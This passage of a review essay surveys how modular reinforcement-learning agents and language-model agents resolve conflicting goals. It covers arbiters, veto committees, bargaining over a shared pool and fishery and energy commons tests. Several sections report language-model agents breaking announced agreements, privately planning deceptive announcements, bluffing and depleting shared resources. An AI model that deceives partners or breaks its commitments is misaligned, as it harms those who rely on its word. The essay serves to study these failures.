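With three or more actions, no rule meets all five. The rescaling rule is the repair that most engineers would try. In the original example it gives the middle 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, against 1 for each extreme, and multiplying the food values by ten makes no difference. Adding a fourth action, "far left", worth 100 to food and nothing to safety, widens the food module's range and so lowers its score for the middle from 0.7 to 0.07. The middle now totals 0.77 and right totals 1, so right overtakes the middle although neither module has changed its value for either action.

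The theorem may not matter much. Simpkins and Isbell justify the independence condition partly as a protection against modules that misreport their preferences, but this justification is weak here because a module that learns only from its own reward cannot gain from misreporting. Without independence, a new action can still change the robot's behaviour even if the robot never takes it, which is awkward to debug but may be tolerable. Universality can also be relaxed. An operator who builds one robot only needs a rule that works for that robot's modules, and can set their rewards on a common scale by hand. The theorem therefore matters most for modules that people want to reuse without changes.

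*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) deals with an agent that is unsure which moral theory is right. It has the same difficulty with scale, because nobody knows how to compare one theory's units with another's. The paper proposes giving each theory influence in proportion to its credibility, regardless of the size of its numbers, and this leads to voting. Random voting would avoid Arrow's theorem, which covers only deterministic votes, but the paper warns that it has significant problems of its own. For example, if a coin toss decides whether the food or safety module gets its favourite action, each gets 5 points on average, while the middle option would give each of them 7 for certain.

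An auction doesn't remove the dependence on scale either. *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) analyses a system that picks each action through a second-price auction. Each bidder represents one action, and all the bids are on the same scale because they come from the same reward. If bidders represented separate goals and bid their own *Q*-values, multiplying the food rewards by ten would make the food module win the auction.

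### An arbiter with a reward of its own

Bhat and colleagues proposed accepting a "benevolent dictator", a module whose only job is to choose among the others. Simpkins and Isbell built one, called Arbi-Q. The programmer writes a reward for the agent's overall goal, and the arbiter uses it to learn which module to put in charge in each situation. That module then takes the action it ranks highest. The arbiter never reads the modules' *Q*-values, so their scale can't affect the arbiter's choice.

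In the rabbit test of Arbi-Q, the food module earned 1 for eating and lost 0.1 for every step without food, while the wolf module lost 1 for meeting the wolf and earned 0.1 for every step without meeting it. When the wolf module's rewards were multiplied by ten, as if a different programmer had supplied that module, the version that added *Q*-values settled at a clearly lower score, while Arbi-Q's score didn't fall. Arbi-Q learned to let the wolf module decide when the wolf was close and the food module decide otherwise. Firms sometimes handle conflicting goals similarly, by attending to them in turn.

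The comparison slightly favours Arbi-Q, because Simpkins and Isbell trained its arbiter on the same score they used to judge the results. This advantage can't have been large, since the two methods did about equally well when the rewards were comparable. More seriously, Arbi-Q always takes the action that one of the modules ranks highest, so it could never choose the middle in the food and safety example. The experiment also covers just one small grid with two modules.

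Arbi-Q still requires someone outside the modules to decide how to weigh eating against safety, as in the Open RAN example. They do this by setting the overall reward, which in Arbi-Q's case was 1 for food, 0.5 for a step with neither food nor the wolf, and 0 for meeting the wolf.

Replacing the modules with one program and one reward narrows the choice of rules even further. John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem shows that, under certain conditions, a group's combined utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves an analogous result for reinforcement learning, which limits a single reward function to weighted sums of the separate objectives. A designer who wants the max-min rule generally can't get it by writing one reward, but keeping the modules separate leaves such rules available.

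### Do separate modules learn better?

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which conflict between modules was useful. A simulated animal had to keep four internal levels, comparable to blood sugar or hydration, near a target of 5. The levels started at 0.5 and drained slowly. Four resources lay in different parts of a grid, so staying next to one topped up its level while the other three ran down. The animal could see only the squares around it and had 30,000 steps to learn.

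One version used a single neural network, rewarded for reducing the combined distance from all four targets. The other used four smaller networks, each rewarded for only one level, and added their *Q*-values to pick an action. Both had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters and received the same information.

The first comparison concerned exploration. Learning programs normally take many random actions early on, so that they don't settle too soon on a mediocre strategy. The single network improved as Dulberg and colleagues lengthened this random phase, up to 10,000 steps. The modular version did as well as or better than the best single networks with only one step of it, and one random action in a hundred after that. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the modules explore for one another, because when the thirst module controls the agent, it takes the agent to places the hunger module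 would never have chosen, and the hunger module learns from what happens there.

In the second comparison, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20 halfway through each of 50 runs, a value neither version had been exposed to before. The modular version kept the other three levels steady, while the single network lost control of them and didn't clearly recover.

This second result shows a danger of combining rewards badly, but it doesn't show that a single network is fragile however its rewards are combined. The single network's reward came from the square root of the sum of the four deviations, each raised to the fourth power. When the other levels are on target, correcting a level that is off by 1 brings a reward of 1. Once another level is stuck 15 above its target, the same correction brings only √50,626 − √50,625, or about 0.002, while the hunger module would still receive 1. The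 single network therefore lost most of its learning signal because of the formula that combined its goals. A plain sum of squared deviations wouldn't have had this effect.

The modular version did well even though its modules used Q-learning and so made the mistake that Russell and Zimdars identified. The low discount factor is a likely reason. It was 0.5, so a reward three steps away counted for only an eighth of its value, and misjudging which module would control later actions would do little harm. Dulberg and colleagues describe the grid as a toy environment and name better arbiters as future work. They expect the benefits to grow with more goals and richer environments, but this experiment doesn't test that.

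### Modular agents in 2026

More recent work has focused on the arbiter. In *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning*, Staples (2026) trained a simulated animal to reach food while avoiding obstacles and a moving predator. Four controllers, for stabilising, avoiding, approaching and exploring, each propose a movement and a priority. The arbiter turns the priorities into weights that sum to 1 and uses them to blend the proposals, so it could in principle produce a compromise that no controller proposed.

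By the end of training, one controller usually had nearly all the weight at any given moment, partly because the training formula penalised spreading the weight around. Over six runs, the modular agent's average score was −2,799, against −3,778 for a single network with memory and −4,728 for one without (scores closer to zero are better). The modular agent's scores also varied the most between runs, with a standard deviation of 964, so six runs are too few to be confident about its lead over the network with memory. A three-run version of the experiment gave the same ranking but much better scores for all three, including −515 for the modular agent, which suggests that luck plays a large part.

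*Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (Shtossel and Kaminka, 2026) uses modules to save memory. Small robots that collect objects together have to learn how to avoid one another, but many have less than 200 kilobytes of memory. Each of a simulated robot's eight sensors had its own learner, which recommended a direction for the whole robot. A fixed procedure called the council added up the recommendations, gave some credit to adjacent directions, and drew the robot's direction at random from the result. The eight learners needed 16 stored states in total, while a single learner would have needed 256. If the sensors also reported which way a neighbouring robot was heading, the eight learners would need 72 states and a single learner about 43 million.

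The results varied with the layout. With one base in the centre, all the methods performed about equally with up to 12 robots, and the single learner did best when the arena was crowded. With the base in a corner, the modular robots did better than the single learner at low densities and worse at high ones. With two bases, the modular robots beat random movement but did worse than a standard collision-avoidance program that doesn't learn. Shtossel and Kaminka think that two bases made each module's narrow view ambiguous, which made the modules' joint decisions inconsistent.

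In both studies, all the modules in an agent learn from a shared reward, so they don't have separate goals. The swarm robot's learners disagree because each gets input from a different direction, which is closer to a conflict of beliefs. The evidence on conflicting goals still comes mainly from small grids like those of Dulberg and colleagues and of Simpkins and Isbell.

### Committees in which every member has a veto

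An arbiter can avoid comparing the modules' values if it changes course only when no module objects. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) gives the example of a two-member committee choosing a pizza. One member prefers to have pepperoni, the other prefers to have mushroom, and either can veto a change. The committee will swap a plain pizza for one with either topping, and a pizza with one topping for one with both. But it won't swap a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one, or the reverse.

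No single utility function describes this behaviour. An agent with a utility function would either prefer one of the two pizzas and always trade towards it, or value them equally and be willing to trade in both directions. The committee keeps whichever it has. Wentworth argues that nobody can exploit the committee for this, because it never pays for a series of trades that returns it to where it started. He also shows that a committee with vetoes can represent any preferences without cycles. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension, which is two for the pizza example.

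In the robot example, the scale of each module's scores doesn't affect the veto rule, which uses only the direction of each module's preference. The drawback is that the outcome depends on the starting point. If the robot is already set to go left, the food module vetoes the middle because its score would fall by 3 points, even though the safety module's score would rise by 7. If the robot is already set to go down the middle, it keeps that route. The summed-value rule would choose the middle from any starting point.

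*Why Not Subagents?* (2023) counters that the members of such a committee have reason to make contracts until the whole behaves as if it had one utility function. Suppose the committee has a mushroom pizza, and a seller offers to swap it for a pepperoni pizza, then swap that for a mushroom pizza with a free drink. Both members would like the drink, but the member who prefers mushroom vetoes the first swap, so they never get it. They would do better if they agreed not to block each other's swaps, and enough such agreements would amount to an exchange rate between mushroom and pepperoni.

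A commenter under *Why Not Subagents?* replied that this counts only against a short-sighted veto, in which members judge one trade at a time. The objection seems right in the pizza seller's case. If the committee voted on both swaps together, it would approve them and still have no preference between plain mushroom and pepperoni. Wentworth's original argument also leaves out uncertainty, and he calls extending it to uncertain outcomes an open problem.

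### Parties that predict differently

When the parties disagree about what will happen, they may both prefer a plan in which control depends on the outcome. Suppose that A and B share a machine, and each gets 10 points on days when it chooses the machine's task and 0 on other days. A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of rain tomorrow, and B thinks 20 per cent. If they toss a coin for control, each expects 5 points. If instead A chooses when it rains and B chooses when it stays dry, each expects 8 points by its own forecast. Both prefer the second plan, so the coin toss isn't Pareto-efficient given their beliefs.

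Andrew Critch's work on negotiable reinforcement learning generalises this. A policy that is Pareto-efficient by the parties' own beliefs shifts weight towards whoever predicts better. This happens because the policy maximises a weighted sum of the parties' expected payoffs, and each expected payoff is calculated using that party's own probabilities for the possible observations. If party *i* starts with weight *w*ᵢ and gave observation *o* the probability *P*ᵢ(*o*), then after *o* the policy acts as if the party's weight were *w*ᵢ × *P*ᵢ(*o*). With equal starting weights, one rainy day leaves A and B with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a ratio of 4 to 1. After a second rainy day with the same forecasts, the ratio is 16 to 1. If both parties had made the same forecasts, it would have stayed at 1 to 1.

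The parties have in effect made a bet, which the loser may regret. B agreed to the plan but would now prefer to return to equal weights, so the disagreement remains and the plan works only if B can't withdraw. For modules inside one machine, the bet may also defeat the operator's purpose, because a safety module that predicts many dangers that never appear would gradually lose influence even though avoiding danger matters just as much as before. An operator who builds both modules can instead give them the same forecasts, which removes the reason to bet and leaves the weights where the operator set them.

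## How do language-model agents bargain over a common pool?

Language-model agents usually exchange messages and then each decide what to take, rather than giving an arbiter action values to compare. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) tests how well this works in a game where two agents buy from one pool and earn nothing if they overdraw it.

### A game of private projects

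In a four-round game, two agents buy from a shared pool that holds 10 units of wood, 10 of stone and 6 of gold at the start of each round. A unit of wood costs 1, stone 1.5 and gold 3, and each agent can spend up to 18 on at most two of the three resources. Each agent has three private projects, which turn fixed bundles of resources into points. The agents can send up to five messages each before they submit their orders separately. If their combined order for any resource exceeds the supply, both score zero for that round.

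Yao and colleagues set the degree of conflict with a compatibility ratio, *M*/(*V*₁ + *V*₂), where *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the most each agent could earn with the pool to itself and *M* is the most they could earn in total when sharing it. At a ratio of 1, both agents can get their best result at once. They tested ratios of about 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

In one of the high-conflict scenarios, agent 1's best project turns 3 stone into 9 points, and agent 2's turns 3 stone and 1 wood into 9 points. Either agent could run its project three times if it were alone, for 27 points, but there isn't enough stone for both to do so:

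| Stone for agents 1 and 2 | Best payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 0 | 27 and 2 | 29 |
| 6 and 4 | 18 and 9 | 27 |
| 5 and 5 | 9 and 13 | 22 |
| 0 and 9 | 2 and 27 | 29 |

The joint optimum is 29, so the ratio is 29/54, or 0.54. An equal split does worst here because agent 1 can't use its last two units of stone.

The joint optimum also gives one agent almost everything. Each agent is instructed to maximise its own reward, so it can reasonably refuse to settle for 2 points. Both could gain by taking turns, which would earn each agent 29 points over two rounds, compared with 18 and 26 from two equal splits, but they rarely did so. In games where the projects stayed the same, the higher earner changed from one round to the next only 16.3 per cent of the time, and only 2.2 per cent of games alternated throughout.

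The experiment had twelve conditions, which varied the level of conflict (three levels), whether the projects changed each round, and whether one agent lost its memory between rounds. Three models formed six pairings, and each pairing played ten games in each condition, for a total of 720 games and 2,880 rounds.

Yao and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), GPT-5 Mini (August 2025) and Qwen 3.5 Flash (February 2026). By October 2026, the first two were about a year old and their makers had released newer generations. None of the three was a flagship model even at the time of testing, so the failure rates are a poor guide to how the strongest current models would behave.

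### Talking mostly prevented collisions

Before the games, the researchers kept only scenarios that every model could solve alone, on its first attempt, when shown both agents' projects. So when a pair fell short, the problem itself wasn't too hard for either model. But solving it alone involved no negotiation, so this baseline doesn't show that either agent could persuade the other to accept the solution.

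A second baseline removed the messages, and this comparison covered only pairs of the same model. At the highest level of conflict, talking raised joint efficiency (the points earned as a share of the joint optimum) from 18.0 to 63.2 per cent and cut the share of rounds in which agents overdrew the pool from 78.2 to 30.5 per cent. When mixed pairs are included, agents still overdrew in 24.7 per cent of high-conflict rounds.

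Void rounds count as zero, so the average for valid rounds can be estimated from the overall average. With talk, 69.5 per cent of rounds were valid and the average over all rounds was 63.2 per cent of the joint optimum, so valid rounds must have averaged about 91 per cent. Without talk, valid rounds averaged an estimated 83 per cent. Talking therefore helped mainly by stopping agents from ordering the same things, and most of the remaining loss came from rounds in which they still did.

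### Where the pairs went wrong

Yao and colleagues attribute the shortfall to four failures: lost history, anchoring, equal splits, and broken commitments. They support the first two with patterns across many games and illustrate the last two with individual transcripts.

Erasing one agent's memory after each round reduced the share of rounds that reached the joint optimum by 7.7 percentage points for pairs of Qwen 3.5 Flash and 6.3 points for pairs of GPT-5 Mini. The share rose slightly for Sonnet 4.5, which tended to use more of the available messages. It also rose for Qwen pairs with fully compatible goals, from 38 to 50 per cent, apparently because the erasure stopped them from repeating a mediocre split.

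The study calls this habit of repeating stubborn anchoring. In games with unchanged projects, 339 rounds avoided an overdraw but missed the joint optimum, and in 29.2 per cent of those cases the agents repeated the same allocation. Repetition isn't always an error, because a pair earning 18 and 9 in the example above can't reach 27 and 2 without a loss for one of them. But the rate was highest, at 46.0 per cent, when goals were fully compatible and a better allocation would have left neither agent worse off.

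Agents also anchored on first proposals. When one agent told the other what to take in the opening round, the pair did exactly as proposed about a fifth of the time, usually before either had explained its projects. In games with fixed projects, the opening proposals that agents followed led to the joint optimum more often than not. They did worse only when the projects changed every round, so the evidence that anchoring is costly is weaker than Yao and colleagues suggest. In a separate study of a conquest game with private deals, *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that language-model agents accepted 67.6 per cent of deals without a counteroffer, compared with 56.3 per cent for humans.

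Both agents ordered the same quantity of some resource in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and about half of those rounds fell short of the joint optimum. In one transcript, agent A proposed 6 stone for itself and 4 for B. Agent B asked for the reverse, because 6 stone would let it run a project twice for 18 points. A suggested 5 each as a compromise and B agreed, but neither fully compared what the alternatives were worth to the pair. Managers who divide corporate budgets also tend to favour even shares.

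The broken commitments are harder to defend, because they often leave both agents with no points. In one game, agent B proposed to take 2 stone and 8 wood and leave 8 stone and 2 wood for agent A. A agreed and ordered exactly its share. B then recalculated its own order from its list of projects, saw that 10 wood would allow two runs worth 18 points, and ordered 10. The combined order was 12 wood, so both scored zero. Yao and colleagues call this proposer amnesia, although B's private reasoning mentioned the stone they had discussed.

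In another game, an agent proposed to take 6 stone, and its partner agreed to take the other 4 and bought them. The first agent then announced that it would take all 10 and tried to, reasoning that its partner could still get the stone it needed. The agent hadn't simply forgotten the agreement, but it gained nothing by breaking it, and it could have foreseen that overdrawing would leave it with nothing.

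The researchers had language models label every round to see how common such cases were. The models marked a broken commitment in 41.7 per cent of overdrawn rounds and 7.4 per cent of rounds that reached the joint optimum. These figures are approximate because agreement with human labels on 40 rounds was only moderate to good, and the definition also covered soft statements of intent, such as an agent saying it was leaning towards stone.

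### What full information left unsolved

If the agents had failed only because they didn't know each other's projects, showing them everything at the start should have fixed the problem. Yao and colleagues tried this in 120 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini:

| Measure | Private projects | Projects shown to both |
|---|---|---|
| Joint efficiency | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds overdrawn | 12.3% | 8.1% |
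| Rounds at the joint optimum | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Equal splits that missed the optimum | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Stubborn anchoring | 23.1% | 46.7% |
| Broken commitments | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| Incompatible beliefs about the task | 37.5% | 1.0% |

Giving the agents information nearly eliminated their conflicts of belief. It also removed most of the wasteful equal splits, presumably because the agents could now see what they would lose by dividing the pool evenly. But they broke commitments almost as often as before, and they repeated unsatisfactory allocations twice as often.

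For this pair of models, the result shows that missing information about each other's projects can't fully explain the gap. Conflicting goals could explain part of what remains, since an agent may identify the joint optimum but reject it because it would get only 2 points. But they can't explain all of it, because the agents still often missed the optimum when their goals were fully compatible and neither had anything to concede. In that case, showing them each other's projects lowered the share of rounds at the optimum from 69.4 to 64.4 per cent.

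In a smaller test with Qwen and Sonnet under high conflict, telling the agents to start by disclosing their projects raised the share of rounds at the optimum from 20.7 to 28.8 per cent. Telling them instead to reason about the other party's goals lowered it to 16.3 per cent. With only 20 games, these differences could partly be due to chance.

### Failing to agree, and failing to do what was agreed

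Two agents can overdraw a common pool because they never find a split that both would accept, or because they accept one and then don't carry it out. Better proposals help with the first problem, but the second calls for enforcement, such as software that records an accepted split and refuses any order that departs from it. Such software would have prevented the overdraws in both transcripts above.

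*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) studies failure to agree in isolation. One model, Qwen3-Next-80B, played three representatives, each instructed to get the most for its own group. One representative requested a plan, another chose the single plan to put to a vote, and any of the three could veto it. If the plan was vetoed, every group received a fallback payoff.

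In one game, the fallback was worth 41, 42 and 42 points to the first, second and third representatives. The second requested a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but the first proposed one worth 77, 33 and 71. The second vetoed it, so everyone got the fallback. The first could have proposed a plan worth 57, 47 and 50, which would have given all three more than the fallback and given the first more than the plan the second had requested.

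The proposer had access to all the payoffs and the three-vote requirement, yet only 6 of 60 games ended in a deal that benefited everyone. When Ali also showed it how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31, even though the proposer could have worked out this count from the payoffs. Even 31 is unimpressive, because two of the four plans benefited everyone and a random choice would have picked one of them half the time. The voters were given a direct comparison of their own payoffs, and they approved every plan that helped all three groups. When a plan would have harmed one group, that group's representative always vetoed it.

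Removing the veto didn't help the weaker party. In an earlier set of games with GPT-4.1, 15 of 24 proposals passed under majority rule, all at one group's expense. Only two passed under unanimity, and both benefited everyone.

Language models can reach good agreements in other settings. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), pairs of models negotiated written contracts, and several results were on or near the exact Pareto frontier when chance played no part. These results are compatible with the coordination failures in the purchasing game because the tests measured each contract's value assuming both sides would perform it. The purchasing game also counts what happens after negotiation, when much of the loss occurred.

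### Slips or planned deception?

The broken commitments in the purchasing game look mostly like poor follow-through, but *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found more deliberate ones. Agents in groups of five played six games of ten rounds each, in which they wrote a private plan, publicly announced an action, and then chose their real action. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. The first two were flagship models, which the purchasing game did not include, though newer generations had overtaken them by October 2026.

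One of the games was the diner's dilemma, in which the group splits a restaurant bill evenly, so each diner gains by ordering an expensive meal that the others mostly pay for. GPT-5.2 broke its announcement in 96.7 per cent of cases in this game, and it had nearly always stated the deviation beforehand in its private plan. But the rate depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in a game where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort in the group, but it broke 61.9 per cent in one where a single volunteer had to take a loss for everyone's benefit.

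Incentives probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. A diner gains by announcing a cheap meal and ordering an expensive one, whereas a buyer who breaks an agreement and overdraws the pool gets nothing. The prompts may also matter. Shi and colleagues asked each agent to plan its action and its announcement separately, which encourages it to consider making them different. The purchasing game's instructions also suggested deception, giving "They might want gold. I should bluff." as an example of private reasoning.

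An agent can break its announcement without hurting anyone. Groups of Llama agents usually announced an expensive meal and then ordered a cheap one, and they earned more than the GPT-5.2 groups. *Empty Commitments* (2026) distinguishes promises that were impossible to keep from the start from those an agent could have kept but didn't. An agent that loses its memory after each round can't reliably honour an offer to take its turn next time, however sincere the offer looks. Agents can also say they agree with a decision they would reject in private, which is a separate problem from failing to carry it out.

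### Mixed pairs of models

Under high conflict, pairs of different models often did better in the purchasing game than pairs of the same model. Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 Mini reached 79.8 per cent joint efficiency, compared with 63.7 per cent for two Sonnets and 68.2 per cent for two GPT-5 Minis. GPT-5 Mini with Qwen reached 74.0 per cent, but Qwen with Sonnet only matched the Sonnet pair. Yao and colleagues suggest that differences in behaviour help agents coordinate when their goals conflict.

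The benefit came from overdrawing the pool less often. Sonnet paired with GPT-5 Mini overdrew in 10.6 per cent of high-conflict rounds, less than half the rate of either model paired with a copy of itself. They reached the joint optimum in 34.4 per cent of rounds, slightly less often than two GPT-5 Minis did. The advantage shrank as the agents' goals became more compatible, and at the middle level of conflict GPT-5 Mini did worse with Qwen than with a copy of itself.

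Shi and colleagues found that a single Llama agent scored well below the other models when they played the diner's dilemma in mixed groups. In a group with four GPT-5.2 agents, Llama averaged 0.82 points per round and the others averaged 2.37. With four Claude agents, Llama averaged 0.02 and the others 2.62. Llama behaved as though the announcements were binding, and ordered cheap meals when the others said they would. The other models ordered what they liked. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten.

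Both findings can be true because joint efficiency doesn't show how a pair divided its points. The group with one Llama agent and four GPT-5.2 agents averaged about 2.06 points per agent, compared with 2.00 for five GPT-5.2 agents, so the mixed group would look better if only total points were compared. The unequal outcome also depended on which models played together, since Claude and GPT-5.2 earned the same when paired.

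### Training agents to negotiate

Further training can change how agents bargain, but the direction of the change depends on what the training rewards. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models on games that included dividing items. Each agent claims a quantity, and if the claims exceed the supply, the game scales them down in proportion. If both claim all of 10 hats, each gets 5. If a hat is worth 10 points to one agent and 1 to the other, this split earns them 55 points in total. Giving every hat to the first agent would earn 100, and the second could benefit from other items or later rounds.

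The models started out fairly cooperative, but ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded each agent for its own points, made them greedy in every game. Overclaiming earned more points, so training reinforced it without any explicit reward for greed.

Piche and colleagues countered this with Advantage Alignment. An agent's advantage, *A*, is how much better an action turned out for it than expected, and ordinary training strengthens actions in proportion to it. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage at time *t* with

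*A*¹ₜ + *βγA*²ₜ Σₖ﹤ₜ *γ*ᵗ⁻ᵏ*A*¹ₖ.

Here *A*²ₜ is the partner's advantage, *γ* makes older rounds count for less, and *β* sets the strength of the extra term. Training favours actions that help the partner when agent 1 has been doing well (the sum is positive) and discourages them when it has been doing badly (the sum is negative). The agent learns to return good treatment and to stop cooperating with a greedy partner. Agents trained this way earned more in total and resisted exploitation. The method needs both agents' rewards during training, which are easy to get if one operator owns both agents but difficult to get if they belong to different firms.

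Training can also make agents firmer. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), small models trained with reinforcement learning rejected more offers. In a job-interview game, they used phrases such as "final offer" in 43 per cent of messages, up from 2 per cent. They generally stayed polite.

In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained language models to reach agreement. They gave two copies of Qwen3-14B, a small model from 2025, opposing values, such as cutting costs and maximising quality, and had them discuss moral and practical dilemmas for up to seven turns. Another model judged whether they had agreed and, if so, scored their final answer for "collective agency", a mixture of knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. The reward was zero if they failed to agree.

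The agreement rate rose from about 91 to 97 per cent during training, and the average discussion shortened from 2.3 rounds to 1.9. A separate judging model preferred the trained model's answers on conflict resolution to the original model's in 57 to 63 per cent of comparisons. But the reward did not measure how well the answer served each of the two values, so an agent that gave up its own value early could still receive the full reward. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may mean premature compromise.

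In one example, a therapist learns that a client committed a crime for which someone else is in prison. One agent has to defend confidentiality and the other justice for the prisoner. The trained model proposed guiding the client towards confessing voluntarily, which satisfies both values if the client agrees but otherwise leaves the therapist to choose between them.

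## Do groups of agents preserve a resource that renews itself?

The pool in the purchasing game refilled every round, however much the agents had taken. Many shared resources don't work this way. Fish left in a lake breed, so this month's catch affects how many fish there are next month. A group that agrees on how to divide every catch can still run out of fish by catching too many.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a test of this problem for language-model agents. In the standard game, five agents fish the same lake for up to twelve months. Each month they choose their catches separately and then talk. Other versions replace the fishery with a pasture or a pollution problem.

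### The arithmetic of the lake

The lake holds at most 100 units of fish. After each month's catch, the remaining stock doubles, up to that limit, so if the stock is *S* and the group catches *H*, next month's stock is min(100, 2(*S* − *H*)). The fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5.

If the agents catch half the stock, it returns to the same size by the next month. The most they can sustain is therefore half of a full lake each month, or 50 units, which is 10 per agent. Over twelve months, each agent would catch 120 units.

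The effect of a small excess grows quickly. Suppose four agents take 10 units each per month and the fifth takes 11. The stock at the start of each month is then 100, 98, 94, 86, 70 and 38, because each month the extra unit adds to the shortfall and the total then doubles. In the sixth month, the agents try to take 51 units, but the lake has only 38. If the fifth agent takes 20 instead, the lake runs out in the third month.

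The greedy agent also loses in the long run. At 11 units a month, it would have about 63 when the lake ran out, compared with 120 after 12 months if it had taken 10 a month. An agent that looks only one month ahead may still take the extra unit, because a unit taken now is worth 1, while a unit left in the lake becomes 2, which gives each of the five agents 0.4 when split equally.

If the fifth agent takes 20 every month, the other four can still save the lake by cutting their catches to 7.5 each, which keeps the total at 50. Over a year, the greedy agent catches 240 and the others 90 each. Anyone who monitored only the stock would see no difference between this group and one that shared equally.

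### Groups without rules or leaders

Researchers studied shared harvests before language models. In 2017, for example, Pérolat and colleagues used agents trained by reinforcement learning. GovSim's agents could read the rules and discuss them, but most groups still failed to sustain the resource. As Borah (2026) summarises the finding in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, only a small fraction of models succeeded, and the others failed mostly because they couldn't reason about the long-term consequences of what they took.

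Later results depend heavily on the game. In Borah's own version, four equal agents share a pool of $120 that doubles in the same way. Five of the six models in the main comparison kept the pool going for all twelve rounds in every run. But this game also rewards agents for what they leave in the pool. An agent that takes another $3 gains 1 point but loses 0.75 from its share of the remaining pool, so its net gain from taking more is only 0.25 points.

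*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents did with what they could have done. Four copies of one model each managed an electricity user that had 7.25 kWh to spare by day and needed 10 kWh at night, so together the users were 11 kWh short each round. They could draw this from a shared reserve or switch off some of their demand, and the grid covered any shortage. Each agent had instructions to keep its own supply going. The agents couldn't talk to each other or see what the others had taken.

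The reserve held up to 60 kWh and renewed itself fastest when half full. The researchers varied this peak rate from 13.75 kWh a round, which was more than enough, down to 9.17 kWh. Even at the lowest setting, the agents could have kept the reserve half full if each had given up just under 0.5 kWh per night.

The table shows the reserve gap, the average proportion by which the reserve fell below the level of fastest renewal. A gap of 0 means the reserve never fell below that level. Each model's figure is the average of ten runs of 24 rounds.

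| | Renewal equals demand | Demand 10% above peak renewal | Demand 20% above peak renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.000 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Calculated: patient planner or patient individuals | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Calculated: impatient individuals | 0.000 | 0.356 | 0.582 |

The last two rows come from calculations rather than language models. A social planner chooses one policy for all four users to maximise their combined service. Under open access, each user chooses what is best for itself, given what the others do. With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, both calculations preserved the reserve, so selfishness alone can't explain why the language models drained it. With a factor of 0.90, a benefit twelve rounds away counts for 28 per cent of its value, compared with 54 per cent at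 0.95, and open access drained the reserve about as badly as the Grok agents did.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the groups behaved like impatient optimisers. The same pattern could appear if the agents misunderstood the renewal rule or failed to coordinate, so they don't claim to have measured how a model values the future.

They also call the over-use self-defeating, which is clearer for some models than for others. Their calculations assume an endless run, but the actual runs stopped after 24 rounds, a limit the agents didn't know. At the harshest setting, keeping the reserve half full for 24 rounds would have meant switching off about 44 kWh of electricity use, which the study's payoff formula treats as equal to 22 kWh of grid power. The Gemini agents used about 40 kWh of grid power and the Grok agents 28, so both did worse than if they had kept the reserve half full,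 even within 24 rounds. The GPT agents used 17 kWh, plus the grid-power equivalent of whatever they switched off, so they may not have done worse by then. They would have soon afterwards, because all their runs emptied the reserve.

### Letting agents write binding rules

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let GovSim agents make laws. Each of five agents needed 7 fish a round. An agent that caught fewer drew on its savings, and it left the game for good when those couldn't cover the gap. After fishing, any agent could propose a law, such as a catch limit, a fine or a payment to poorer agents, written as a short computer program. Software tested the program, the agents voted, and a law with majority support then ran automatically every round. Each condition had 40 runs, five for each of eight models from four companies.

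When the lake could supply 50 fish a round and the agents needed 35, laws raised the share of groups that lasted twelve rounds without anyone starving from 52.5 per cent (21 of 40) to 75 per cent (30 of 40). The groups without laws could still talk, but nearly half of them failed. The improvement with laws was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for making six such comparisons, so the evidence for it is promising but not secure.

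The benefit of laws disappeared under scarcity. In the harshest version, the lake's capacity shrank until it could supply only 28 fish a round. One of the 40 groups with laws succeeded, compared with none of those without. In a milder version, where supply fell to 32.5 fish a round, 5 per cent of groups succeeded with or without laws.

Twenty-eight fish feed exactly four of the five agents. An equal split gives each agent 5.6 fish, which is too few to survive on, so a group without savings had to lose a member. The agents often proposed removing somebody, but they passed only 1.6 per cent of the proposals whose preview named who would be removed, compared with 35 per cent of proposals for catch limits. In the harshest version, 91 of the 118 removal proposals that named anyone would have removed at least two agents at once.

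The wording and timing of a proposal affected the vote more than its consequences did. Rehm had the models vote repeatedly on the same law to remove an agent. The law won 8 per cent of votes when removal was immediate and the preview named the agent, and 55 per cent when removal was delayed to a later round and the preview showed no effect yet. Most voters in the delayed case still mentioned the removal in their reasons. In a related test under fatal scarcity, 91 per cent of agents accepted their own removal after a sentence about duty to the community, but 2.5 per cent did after one about self-interest. Such votes do not reliably predict how an agent would vote if the same law were described differently.

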